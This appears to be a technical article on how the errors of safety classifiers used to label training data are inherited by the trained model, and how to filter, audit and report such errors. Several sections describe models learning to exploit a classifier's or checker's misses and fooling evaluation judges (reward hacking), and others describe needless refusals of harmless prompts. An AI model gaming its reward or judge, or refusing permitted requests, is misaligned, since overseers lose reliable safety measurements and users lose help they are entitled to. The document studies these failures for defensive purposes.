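Raising the example classifier's flagging threshold might lower its false-positive rate from 5% to 1% and raise its false-negative rate from 20% to 35%. If 10% of responses are unsafe, the share of kept pairs in which both responses are safe then falls from 35% to about 12%, while the unsafe share of chosen responses rises from 2.3% to 3.8%. The change needs no extra computing, but 10,000 prompts now yield 1,158 correct pairs instead of 1,368.

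The right choice depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does. Among 1,000 responses, 100 of them unsafe, the higher threshold causes 15 more misses and 36 fewer false flags. It is worth using if a miss does less than 2.4 times as much harm as a false flag. For any base rate, the break-even ratio is

$$\frac{(1-u)\times(5\%-1\%)}{u\times(35\%-20\%)}$$

which is 26 when 1% of responses are unsafe and 0.27 when half are.

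The harm from a missed unsafe response depends on the training method. In DPO, the missed response becomes the chosen one in a both-unsafe pair only if the other response is also unsafe, which is rare at a low base rate. Per 10,000 prompts, the higher threshold removes about 610 both-safe pairs and adds only 14 both-unsafe ones. If the classifier's verdict is the reward, as in some GRPO pipelines, training rewards every missed response. The higher threshold lowers *J* from 0.75 to 0.64 and, if the classifier always misses the same responses, raises the floor on unsafe responses from 2.3% to 3.8%. The higher threshold therefore suits DPO better than GRPO, although a model trained with DPO still learns nothing about the kinds of harm the classifier misses.

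One threshold rarely suits every harm category. A developer who considers a miss five times as bad as a false flag should use the higher threshold for a category in which 1% of responses are unsafe, and the lower one for a category in which 10% are. The choice also depends on severity, since missing an insult does less damage than missing instructions for making a poison.

Two versions of Nvidia's guard model, Aegis Guard, illustrate the effect of the base rate. The defensive version counts content marked "needs caution" as harmful, and the permissive version counts it as harmless. GuardReasoner, by Liu and colleagues, reports that the defensive version had a slightly higher F1 score on BeaverTails (74.7 vs. 73.8), where more than half the responses are unsafe. The permissive version had a higher score on WildGuardTest (56.4 vs. 49.1), where about one response in six is harmful.

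Using a separate threshold for each category does not distort the preference pairs, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and usually fall in the same category. But each threshold needs its own human-labelled sample. With only 30 unsafe responses in a category, the false-negative rate is so uncertain that the threshold that looks best may do so only by chance.

### Leaving out doubtful verdicts

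A developer can also use both thresholds, labelling responses above the higher one unsafe and those below the lower one safe, and discarding those in between. The table compares the three rules, with pair counts per 10,000 prompts at a base rate of 10%.

| Rule | Correct | Both safe | Both unsafe | Flipped | Share correct | Share correct at *u* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 1,368 | 770 | 32 | 18 | 62.5% | 77.7% |
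| Higher threshold | 1,158 | 160 | 46 | 6 | 84.5% | 72.8% |
| Both, middle discarded | 1,112 | 154 | 26 | 4 | 85.8% | 81.4% |

Discarding the middle gives the cleanest pairs at both base rates. It removes only 5% of responses, but those include 15% of all the unsafe ones. The removed responses are also likely to be the borderline cases that could best help a model learn the policy's limits.

Training only on easy cases may leave a model weaker on hard ones. In *TinyV*, a study of answer checkers in mathematics, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions whose answers are easy to check, and another on 5,000 questions that their rule-based checker often marked wrongly. On a test of hard-to-check answers, the first copy scored 53.0% and the second 58.6%, despite the errors in the second copy's rewards. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two training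 sets came from different datasets and half the test questions came from the same dataset as the second copy's training questions.

In the other experiment, reported in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained one toxicity classifier on the third of a tweet dataset that was easiest for an earlier model, another on the hardest third, and another on a random third. The classifier trained on the easiest third wrongly flagged 19.5% of non-toxic tweets in African American English, compared with 16.7% for the random third and 13.7% for the hardest. Dialect predicted the toxicity label best in the easy examples, so training only on those strengthened the bias.

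Giving doubtful labels less weight may be better than discarding them. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics study in which an unreliable checker helped decide which of a model's answers to treat as correct. Using the checker's verdicts to weight the answers improved results in all 15 combinations of model and test, while using them to discard answers made results worse.

### Asking for a second opinion

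Discarding doubtful verdicts leaves the classifier's confident mistakes in place, and finding those requires another source of judgement. In the 2,188 pairs that the example classifier produces with its original threshold, 788 rejected responses are safe and 50 chosen responses are unsafe. A reviewer would therefore find a mistake in more than one in three rejected responses, but in only about one in 44 chosen responses.

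Reviewers should therefore check flagged responses first. The classifier flags 2,500 of the 20,000 responses to the 10,000 prompts. If reviewers read all 2,500 before pairing and overturned every false flag, the both-safe and flipped pairs would disappear. The dataset would then have 1,440 correct pairs and 32 both-unsafe ones, so 98% would be correct.

But reviewers can't find misses by checking flagged responses. About 340 of the 10,000 prompts have one safe response and one unsafe response that the classifier missed. These prompts produce no pair, so reviewers can find the misses only by sampling unflagged responses.

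Reviewers would have to read about 13,000 unflagged responses to find 300 misses, so repairing them one at a time is impractical. A smaller sample can show which kinds of response the classifier misses, and the developer can then rewrite the classifier's instructions or send every response of those kinds to a reviewer. In a programming study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the author similarly sampled 16 programs per task to predict which tests would accept wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

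A second classifier is cheaper than a human reviewer, but its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a response counts as flagged only if two classifiers, each with the example's error rates, both flag it. If their errors are independent, the combined FPR falls from 5% to 0.25%. If their errors on safe responses have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 2.6%. The combined FNR rises from 20% to 36% if their errors are independent, and to 28% if their errors on unsafe responses have a correlation of 0.5.

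Guard models are likely to share errors when they share training data or one is built from another. About 68% of GuardReasoner's training examples come from WildGuard's training set, and the rest come from three other public datasets, including BeaverTails. Aegis Guard is a fine-tuned version of the first Llama Guard. Both HarmBench classifiers were trained on GPT-4's output. A developer who uses GuardReasoner to check WildGuard, or Aegis Guard to check Llama Guard, therefore gets an only partly independent check.

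Models from different companies can share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 items, each with labels from 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

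$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Better ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. The task was not safety labelling, and people disagreed about many of the items. However, Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes when judges chose the better of two responses, a task closer to preference labelling.

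In reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues tested TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecked only the answers a rule-based checker had rejected and could restore their reward. The rule-based checker had rejected about 226,000 answers, of which 38.5% were correct but written in an unexpected form. Xu and colleagues call these errors false negatives, but the errors correspond to a safety classifier's false positives.

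With TinyV, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5%, and its score on hard-to-check answers rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The second checker added only 6% overhead to training. These gains are probably larger than usual, because the researchers chose training questions that the first checker was known to get wrong. Gupta and Joshi also point out that nobody reported how often TinyV approved wrong answers. In a safety pipeline, each such approval would let through a harmful response that the first classifier had caught.

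A developer might instead use a slow but trusted checker for some of the training steps. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, training avoided a plateau when the trusted checker was used on one step in ten, but avoiding a collapse required it on one step in two. For their longest runs, which had 500 steps with 256 responses each, that is 12,800 or 64,000 trusted verdicts. Few developers could afford that many from people, though a larger model might supply them.

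The trusted steps did not repair the flawed checker. In most runs, the model still learned to trigger the checker's mistakes, until the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer. Because the checker then rewarded almost everything, the model learned only from the trusted steps. A safety classifier in the same position would also contribute nothing to training.

### Finding label errors by disagreement

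Some methods can be used to find suspected label errors without a second labeller. The best known is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021. A developer splits the labelled data into parts and predicts the labels of each part with a new model trained on the others. The developer then sets a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability the models gave that label on the examples that carry it. An example is a suspected error if the model gave a different label a probability above that label's threshold.

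Suppose the classifier labels the usual 1,000 responses, 100 of them unsafe. It wrongly flags 45 safe responses at random. Twenty of the unsafe responses are written as stories, and the classifier misses 16 of these but only 4 of the other 80. Suppose the new model learns these rates perfectly.

The new model gives unsafe responses that are not stories a 95% chance of a flag. This is above the average of about 60% for flagged responses, so the method correctly identifies the 4 misses that are not stories as likely errors. It also finds all 45 false flags, though only narrowly. But harmful stories usually pass the classifier, so the model has learned to give them only a 20% chance of a flag. The method therefore finds none of the 16 missed stories.

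A cruder rule that relabels every example where the model's prediction differs from the label would do worse, because it would also change the labels of the 4 harmful stories that the classifier caught. A model trained on the resulting data would learn that every harmful story is safe.

Perplexity-based correction, which Kong, Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, is designed to correct flipped preference pairs. The developer first trains a model on a small set of trusted pairs so that good responses have lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, than bad ones. If the chosen response in a new pair has much higher perplexity than the rejected one, the developer treats the pair as flipped and swaps its labels. The trusted pairs provide information that confident learning lacks, but they help only with the kinds of error they cover. Swapping is also the wrong repair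 for most of a classifier's bad pairs, because a spurious pair is still spurious after a swap. The example dataset has 802 spurious pairs and 18 flipped ones.

Consistent errors also cause problems for methods that try to filter out noise during training. Gupta and Joshi cite work on reinforcement learning from preferences in which errors tied to features of the data badly damaged a leading noise-resistant method in some settings, where a method with no explicit noise removal often did better. Comparing several judges would not catch every consistent error either. On 29 of Kohli's 1,000 items, all nine judges gave the same wrong answer, so there was no disagreement to investigate.

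### Filtering two public datasets

In May 2026, Kumar and colleagues filtered two of the most widely used preference datasets by having GPT-4o-mini label each response safe or unsafe. They kept a pair only if the chosen response was safe and the rejected one was unsafe.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn part |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen response judged unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
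| Rejected response judged safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 6,962 (16.0%) | 3,969 (8.0%) |

Only 11.8% of all pairs survived, though most of the others were labelled correctly by their datasets' own standards. PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators marked the safer of two responses, which is often still harmful. HH-RLHF combines pairs ranked by helpfulness, about 73% of the full dataset, with pairs ranked by harmlessness. The rejected response in a helpfulness pair is usually just a worse answer, which probably accounts for much of the 87.2%. Such pairs are useful for teaching helpfulness but are spurious when used as safety data.

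Even in the harmlessness collection, most chosen responses are harmful or unhelpful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of its chosen conversations themselves. They classed 43.7% as harmful and 44.5% as unhelpful, for instance because the model wrote nonsense or repeated the question. Only 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations. Their harmful share is far above the 6.6% in the filtering study, partly because that study also covered other data. Any safety filter can leave unhelpful responses in the data as the chosen ones, because a nonsensical answer is safe.

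Kumar and colleagues then trained three models that had their built-in safety behaviour removed. The table gives the average share of harmful responses on three safety tests. The last column comes from a separate dataset of 45,175 pairs, which they built from the human labels in BeaverTails.

| Model | Before training | DPO on filtered pairs | DPO on BeaverTails pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.2% | 22.2% | 72.2% |
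| Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 38.1% | 58.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 73.9% | 10.3% | – |

Across the three models, an average of 23.5% of responses were still harmful after DPO on the filtered pairs. Training in stages from easy pairs to hard ones lowered this to 9.9%. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed below 2%. Training on the filtered pairs worked much better than training on four times as many BeaverTails pairs, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that the BeaverTails labels are noisier. But the two datasets also have different prompts, and each BeaverTails prompt supplied about ten pairs on average. Kumar and colleagues did not train on the unfiltered pairs, so the results don't show how much the filter helped.

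The filtered data also contained relatively few prompts about some harms. Prompts from harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts still got harmful responses 29.7% of the time after ordinary DPO, compared with 16.5% for other categories. Some of these categories may be harder, and the paper does not report whether filtering made them rarer. A developer who discards most of a dataset should compare each category's share before and after filtering.

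The filter was itself a safety classifier, and it also made mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 200 responses from their safety tests without seeing the automatic labels. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 93% of the responses, while Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, agreed on only 82%. Of GPT-4o-mini's 14 errors, 13 were unsafe responses that it had labelled safe.

Misses matter a lot in data like PKU-SafeRLHF, where most chosen responses are unsafe. If the filter missed just 5% of the unsafe ones and made no false flags, about a quarter of the chosen responses it passed would still be unsafe. It missed 12% of the unsafe responses among the 200 checked, and at that rate the share would be about 60%. Those 200 responses came from other models, so the true figure for the filtered pairs is unknown. People could estimate it by reading a few hundred of the surviving chosen responses.

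### Relabelling instead of debiasing

A developer who knows or suspects what triggers a consistent error can check for it by removing the trigger from the text and running the classifier again. Zhou and colleagues did this with a dataset of 86,000 tweets whose annotators had often marked African American English as toxic. They used GPT-3 to rewrite the African American English tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the rewritten version non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed 954 labels, about 1% of the dataset.

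They compared a classifier trained on the new labels with ones trained by methods meant to remove bias while leaving the labels alone.

| Training data or method | Non-toxic tweets in African American English wrongly flagged | Gap in flag rates between Black and white authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Training that discounts dialect cues | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Hardest third of the data only | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
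| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

The gap between Black and white authors was measured on a separate set of tweets whose authors had reported their race. Relabelling did best on both measures. The overall F1 score fell slightly, from 92.3 to 91.6, but the test labels contain the same bias, so some of that drop may come from correct predictions being scored as errors.

Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them on average. The researchers warn against using their automatic translations in a real system, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little text in the dialect and can add toxic language. They recommend human translations and annotators who speak the dialect.

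The same test could work for misses. The HarmBench classifier missed far more harmful responses when they read like stories, so running it on a plain summary of each story should recover some of those misses. This takes one rewrite and one extra classifier run per response. The test finds only errors whose trigger the developer has thought to remove. To find the rest, the developer still needs people to read a random sample of what the classifier passed.

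## Testing the trained model for inherited errors

The classifier that labelled the training data cannot show whether the trained model has inherited its mistakes. Training favours responses that this classifier passes, so the unsafe responses that remain are mostly ones it misses. Finding them takes human reviewers and a separately built judge. Further training runs can then show whether the labels caused the model to produce them.

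### Why the labelling classifier cannot grade the result

Suppose the example classifier always makes the same mistakes, and training on its verdicts continues until the model gives only responses that pass. The classifier then flags 0% of responses as unsafe, but 2.3% of them are unsafe, which is the floor calculated earlier.

Correcting for the classifier's known error rates doesn't help. With the FPR of 5% and FNR of 20% from before training, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is

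$$\hat u = \frac{0 - 0.05}{0.75} \approx -6.7\%$$

The estimate is impossible because both error rates have changed. The next table shows how they change during training, assuming a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag.

| | Starting model | After training, β = 0.5 | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 10% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Flagged | 12.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| FNR on this model's responses | 20% | 65% | 100% |
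| FPR on this model's responses | 5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Estimate from the old error rates | 10% | −4.1% | −6.7% |
| Unsafe and passed, as a share of all responses | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% |

At the limit, *J* is zero, so the verdicts contain no information about the unsafe rate. A developer who rounds negative estimates up to zero would report the model as perfectly safe.

The FNR rises here because training removes the unsafe responses that the classifier catches, so a rising FNR does not prove that the model has learned to exploit the classifier. The last row is a better warning sign. It barely changes in this example, but it reached 56% in the earlier example where missed responses earned a helpfulness bonus and β was 0.25.

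A judge can also get worse because the model it assesses makes less obvious mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check answers from the same 15 models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B (the "true negative rate" in the paper). In safety terms, the FNR rose from 32% to 83%. If the checker catches ten wrong answers, there are about 15 in total at the first rate and 59 at the second. Stronger models' errors were harder to catch because they built a consistent argument on an early mistake, whereas weaker models often contradicted themselves.

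That study compared different models, not one model before and after training. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has directly measured how much testing a checker on a fixed set of outputs understates the errors that a model can exploit during reinforcement learning.

### What a single guard's score shows

In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) trained the 2024 model Falcon 11B on 47,077 preference pairs. Its safety score, the share of responses that Llama Guard 3 8B classified as safe, rose from 57.64% to 99.90% on ALERT, a large test of harmful requests with and without jailbreaks.

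Most of that improvement is probably real. The preference labels came from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, so training did not directly select for harmful responses that Llama Guard misses. Toxicity scores from Perspective API also fell, from over 0.6 to below 0.07 in adversarial tests.

The 99.90% score still doesn't measure how many responses were safe. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 8B caught 53.56% of harmful responses across its test sets. If the classifier missed Falcon's harmful responses at the same rate, and every response it flagged was harmful, about 0.2% of responses were unsafe. If the remaining harmful responses were of a kind it rarely catches, the share could be several per cent. A model that refused everything would also get a perfect score, and none of the Falcon paper's tests counted refusals of harmless requests.

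Because Qwen3Guard had supplied the reward, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* used two other judges to evaluate the result, which avoided the most direct form of circularity. The report gives these figures for Qwen3-4B with reasoning mode off.

| Training reward | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
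| Qwen3Guard's verdict only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The judges agree about the model that refuses nearly everything, but they differ by a factor of seven on how often the hybrid model is unsafe (13.5% versus 1.9%). Telling which rate is more accurate would require human labels.

### Checking a random sample by hand

The audit should start with prompts that were not used in training. Some should come from the same source as the training prompts, to test for inherited errors, and others from the people who will use the model. The starting model and the trained model both answer them at their normal sampling settings. Reviewers then label the responses in mixed order, without seeing which model wrote each one or how any classifier rated it.

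In a random sample of 1,000 responses from the example model at its limit, reviewers should find about 23 unsafe ones. This gives an estimate of 2.3%, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, which is precise enough to reject the classifier's figure of 0% and confirm a large fall from 10%. The sample is too small to compare ten harm categories, because each would have only two or three unsafe responses.

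Reviewers' mistakes matter more when unsafe responses are this rare. A majority vote with the 3% error rate estimated earlier would mark about 52 of the 1,000 responses as unsafe, but only 22 of those would actually be unsafe. A more careful reviewer should therefore recheck all 52 and a random sample of the others.

The developer should then run the labelling classifier on the confirmed unsafe responses. After training with β = 0.5, the classifier would miss about 22 of 35 if its errors were fixed, and about 5 of 24 if they were random on every draw. If it catches most of the unsafe responses, its fixed errors are not the main problem, and the cause may be a strong KL penalty or too little training.

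### Using a second judge

A second judge is useful only if the developer has not used it to label or filter the data or to decide when to stop training. It should also be trained on different data from the first judge, for the reasons given in the section on repairing labels. The developer measures the second judge's false positive and false negative rates on the human-labelled responses from the trained model.

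Suppose this judge has an FPR of 3% and an FNR of 40%, and labels 20,000 new responses. Correcting its count for those errors gives an unsafe rate of 2.3% plus or minus about 2 points, a wider margin than the 1,000 human labels give alone. The judge is more useful for finding examples. It would flag about 860 responses, including 276 unsafe ones. Reviewers would need to read about 12,000 randomly chosen responses to find as many.

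*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took the responses that the training reward had scored above the earlier model's and counted how often a separate judge, used only for evaluation, found reward hacking in them. A developer could similarly look for inherited errors by having people read the responses whose safety scores rose most during training.

A model can fool a judge even if that judge was not used to train it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained with reasoning judges also fooled the stronger judge kept for evaluation.

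Jailbreak tests need particular care because an attacker may try the same request many times. A judge with an FPR of 1% has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relies on repeated sampling looked the most successful, but it came last once the researchers accounted for false flags. People should confirm apparent successes before the developer counts them. The same paper proposes a benchmark of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable, with an average accuracy of 70%. This benchmark is suitable for comparing attacks, but it would be a poor test for inherited errors because it leaves out the requests on which judges are least reliable.

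### Testing for needless refusals

An unsafe rate means little without a refusal rate for harmless prompts. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. On three broader safety tests, the share of responses that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

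High refusal rates don't guarantee safety either. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and giving harmful responses to toxic ones. On OR-Bench, one model refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but gave harmful responses to 11.7% of toxic ones. The study's two judges largely agreed about refusals but differed substantially about harmful compliance, so human labels are more useful for checking harm than refusals.

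The measured refusal rate depends strongly on the choice of test. Zhang and colleagues found that the same group of models refused, on average, 12.1% of XSTest prompts, 6.2% of OR-Bench prompts and 40.5% of prompts in their own test, FalseReject. Al Hasan and Biswas found a higher rate on OR-Bench than on XSTest, with Llama-3-8B refusing 11.1% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and 4.2% on XSTest. A developer should therefore run at least two tests and compare the trained model with its starting model on each. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so a refusal rate of 5% has a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points.

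These prompts mostly sound dangerous, so they may not reveal refusals caused by a classifier's less obvious mistakes. To find those refusals, the developer can collect harmless prompts whose safe answers the classifier wrongly flagged, keep them out of training, and match them with similar prompts whose answers it passed. If training raises refusals much more on the first group, the model has probably inherited the classifier's false positives.

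It also helps to include matched prompts that the model should refuse. López-Ávila and colleagues built 1,539 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same political topic. Adding other such pairs to the training data cut refusals of the harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. WildGuard both filtered the training responses and scored these refusals, so any consistent error in how it recognises refusals could affect both the training data and the measured rates.

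*RefusalBench* (2026) combines 141 biology prompts with 15 that a model should refuse at least 95% of the time. It runs each of the 15 five times, but this still tests only 15 different requests. A model that always answers one of them misses the target, even if it always refuses the other 14.

### Comparing subjects, languages and dialects

The most direct comparison gives the model the same request in two dialects or languages, or with different groups named in it. The developer records unsafe responses, refusals, and how often the model's answers use the dialect or mention the group. Running the same test on the starting model shows which gaps existed before training. If refusals rise from 4% to 10% in a dialect and from 4% to 6% in mainstream English, training has added a gap of four points.

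When matched requests aren't available, the mix of prompts can create a false gap. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts and 60% of harmful ones, whichever group they mention. If half the prompts about one group are harmful and a fifth of those about another are, it will refuse 32.5% of the first set and 16% of the second. Al Hasan and Biswas remove this effect by calculating the refusal rate each group would have with the same share of harmful prompts:

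$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{group, adjusted}) = \sum_t P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{group}, t)\,P(t)$$

Here *t* is either harmless or harmful, and *P*(*t*) is its share of the whole test. The adjustment changed the refusal rates by at most 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B. Comparing refusal rates on harmless prompts alone also avoids the problem. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the same test.

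A second judge's own error rates need to be measured for each language and subject. On the Qwen team's test of politically sensitive Chinese responses, WildGuard had an F1 score of 17.7, while the largest Qwen3Guard scored up to 90.4. Much of that difference may come from the teams defining "unsafe" differently. If two judges apply different policies, their disagreement is not evidence of an inherited error.

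### Tracing a fault to the labels

A fault found after training may come from the responses, the wording of the refusals or the training method rather than from the classifier. The clearest test is to retrain with human-corrected labels and change nothing else. In the main example, removing the spurious pairs and reversing the flipped ones would leave 1,386 of the 2,188 pairs. The comparison model should train on a random 1,386 of the original pairs, so that both models have the same amount of data.

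The developer dropped comparisons in which the classifier gave both responses the same verdict, and correcting the remaining pairs cannot restore them. To test whether the classifier's misses caused a fault in the trained model, reviewers have to label the original responses, starting with the suspected kind, such as harmful stories.

If the correction lowers the unsafe rate from 2.3% to 1%, reviewers need to read about 1,500 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each version also needs several training runs, because refusal rates can differ widely between nearly identical runs, as they did in the Arabic refusal study.

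Adding known errors takes less work than removing existing ones. A developer could randomly change some of the classifier's passes to flags, which mostly creates false positives when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose the model refuses 12% of harmless prompts at the original FPR of 5%, 15% at an FPR of 10%, and 18% at an FPR of 15%. Refusals rise by 0.6 points for each point of FPR. Extending this trend back to an FPR of zero gives 9%, so the original false positives account for about 3 of the 12 points.

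This calculation assumes that the harm grows in proportion to the error rate and that the added errors are of the same kind as the classifier's own. In a mathematics study that Gupta and Joshi cite, wrong labels based on the model's own mistakes lowered scores by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Scaling up the first result in proportion would have predicted a loss of 15 points. If the classifier's real mistakes concern informal answers, the added errors should too, because flagging answers at random would probably understate the harm.

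A third method is to label the same responses with two classifiers that make different mistakes, then train a model on each set of labels. In the earlier comparison, for example, Llama Guard missed more unsafe responses than Llama Guard 2 but wrongly flagged fewer safe ones. If label errors cause the models' faults, the model trained with Llama Guard should give more unsafe responses, and the one trained with Llama Guard 2 should refuse more harmless prompts. If both models have the same fault, the labels could still be the cause, because the two classifiers may make some of the same mistakes.

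A control model trained on randomly assigned labels is also useful. If the control has the same fault as the model being tested, the fault can arise without the classifier's verdicts.

The table gives the most likely source of each symptom and a test that could confirm it.

| Symptom | Likely source | Test to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier flags almost nothing, but people find unsafe responses | Consistent misses | Label responses of the missed kind by hand, then retrain |
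| The classifier's score rises while human ratings of safety fall | The model is exploiting misses | Read the responses whose scores rose most; retrain with corrected rewards |
| Needless refusals on a few subjects | False positives paired with refusals | Relabel with a classifier that has a low FPR on those subjects |
| Needless refusals of prompts that share a word such as "kill" | Stock refusal wording | Reword the refusals and keep the labels |
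| A harmless dialect or topic disappears from the answers | False positives between ordinary answers | Correct the verdicts on responses with that feature, then retrain |
| Unsafe responses in one rare category | Too few pairs, or mostly wrong ones | Count and check the pairs in that category; add human-labelled ones |
| Small safety gains everywhere, and the classifier catches most remaining harm | Random errors, a high β or short training | Retrain with corrected labels, then separately with a lower β |

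### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies seldom describe their checkers well enough for others to reproduce the errors. They propose a reporting protocol for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The version below adapts it to safety labels and adds an entry for preference pairs.

| Part of the work | What to report |
|---|---|
| Labelling classifier | Name, version, instructions and threshold; whether it judges prompts, reasoning or final answers; any length limit; the evaluation judge, listed separately |
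| Classifier errors | FPR and FNR with intervals, on the model's own responses at the start and end of training; rates by subject, language, dialect and style; results of attempts to fool the classifier; share of responses with no verdict |
| Preference pairs | Unsafe base rate; shares of correct, flipped, both-safe and both-unsafe pairs in a human-checked sample; number of pairs per subject |
| Training | An independent safety score beside the classifier's score; results for the final and best checkpoints; variation between runs |
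| Evaluation | Unsafe responses and needless refusals, overall and by group; more than one model family; a control trained on random labels; tests newer than the model's training data |
| Release | Classifier verdicts, human labels and code |

Of these entries, the error rates at the end of training are the most specific to inherited errors, because rates from the start can't show that the model has since shifted toward outputs the classifier misjudges.

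The report should also include the written safety policy. Gupta and Joshi distinguish a checker's mistakes from flaws in the standard it applies. In the medical study mentioned earlier, even when a strong judge applied the list of criteria, judges without the list preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Reviewers should therefore record any response they consider dangerous, even if the policy allows it.
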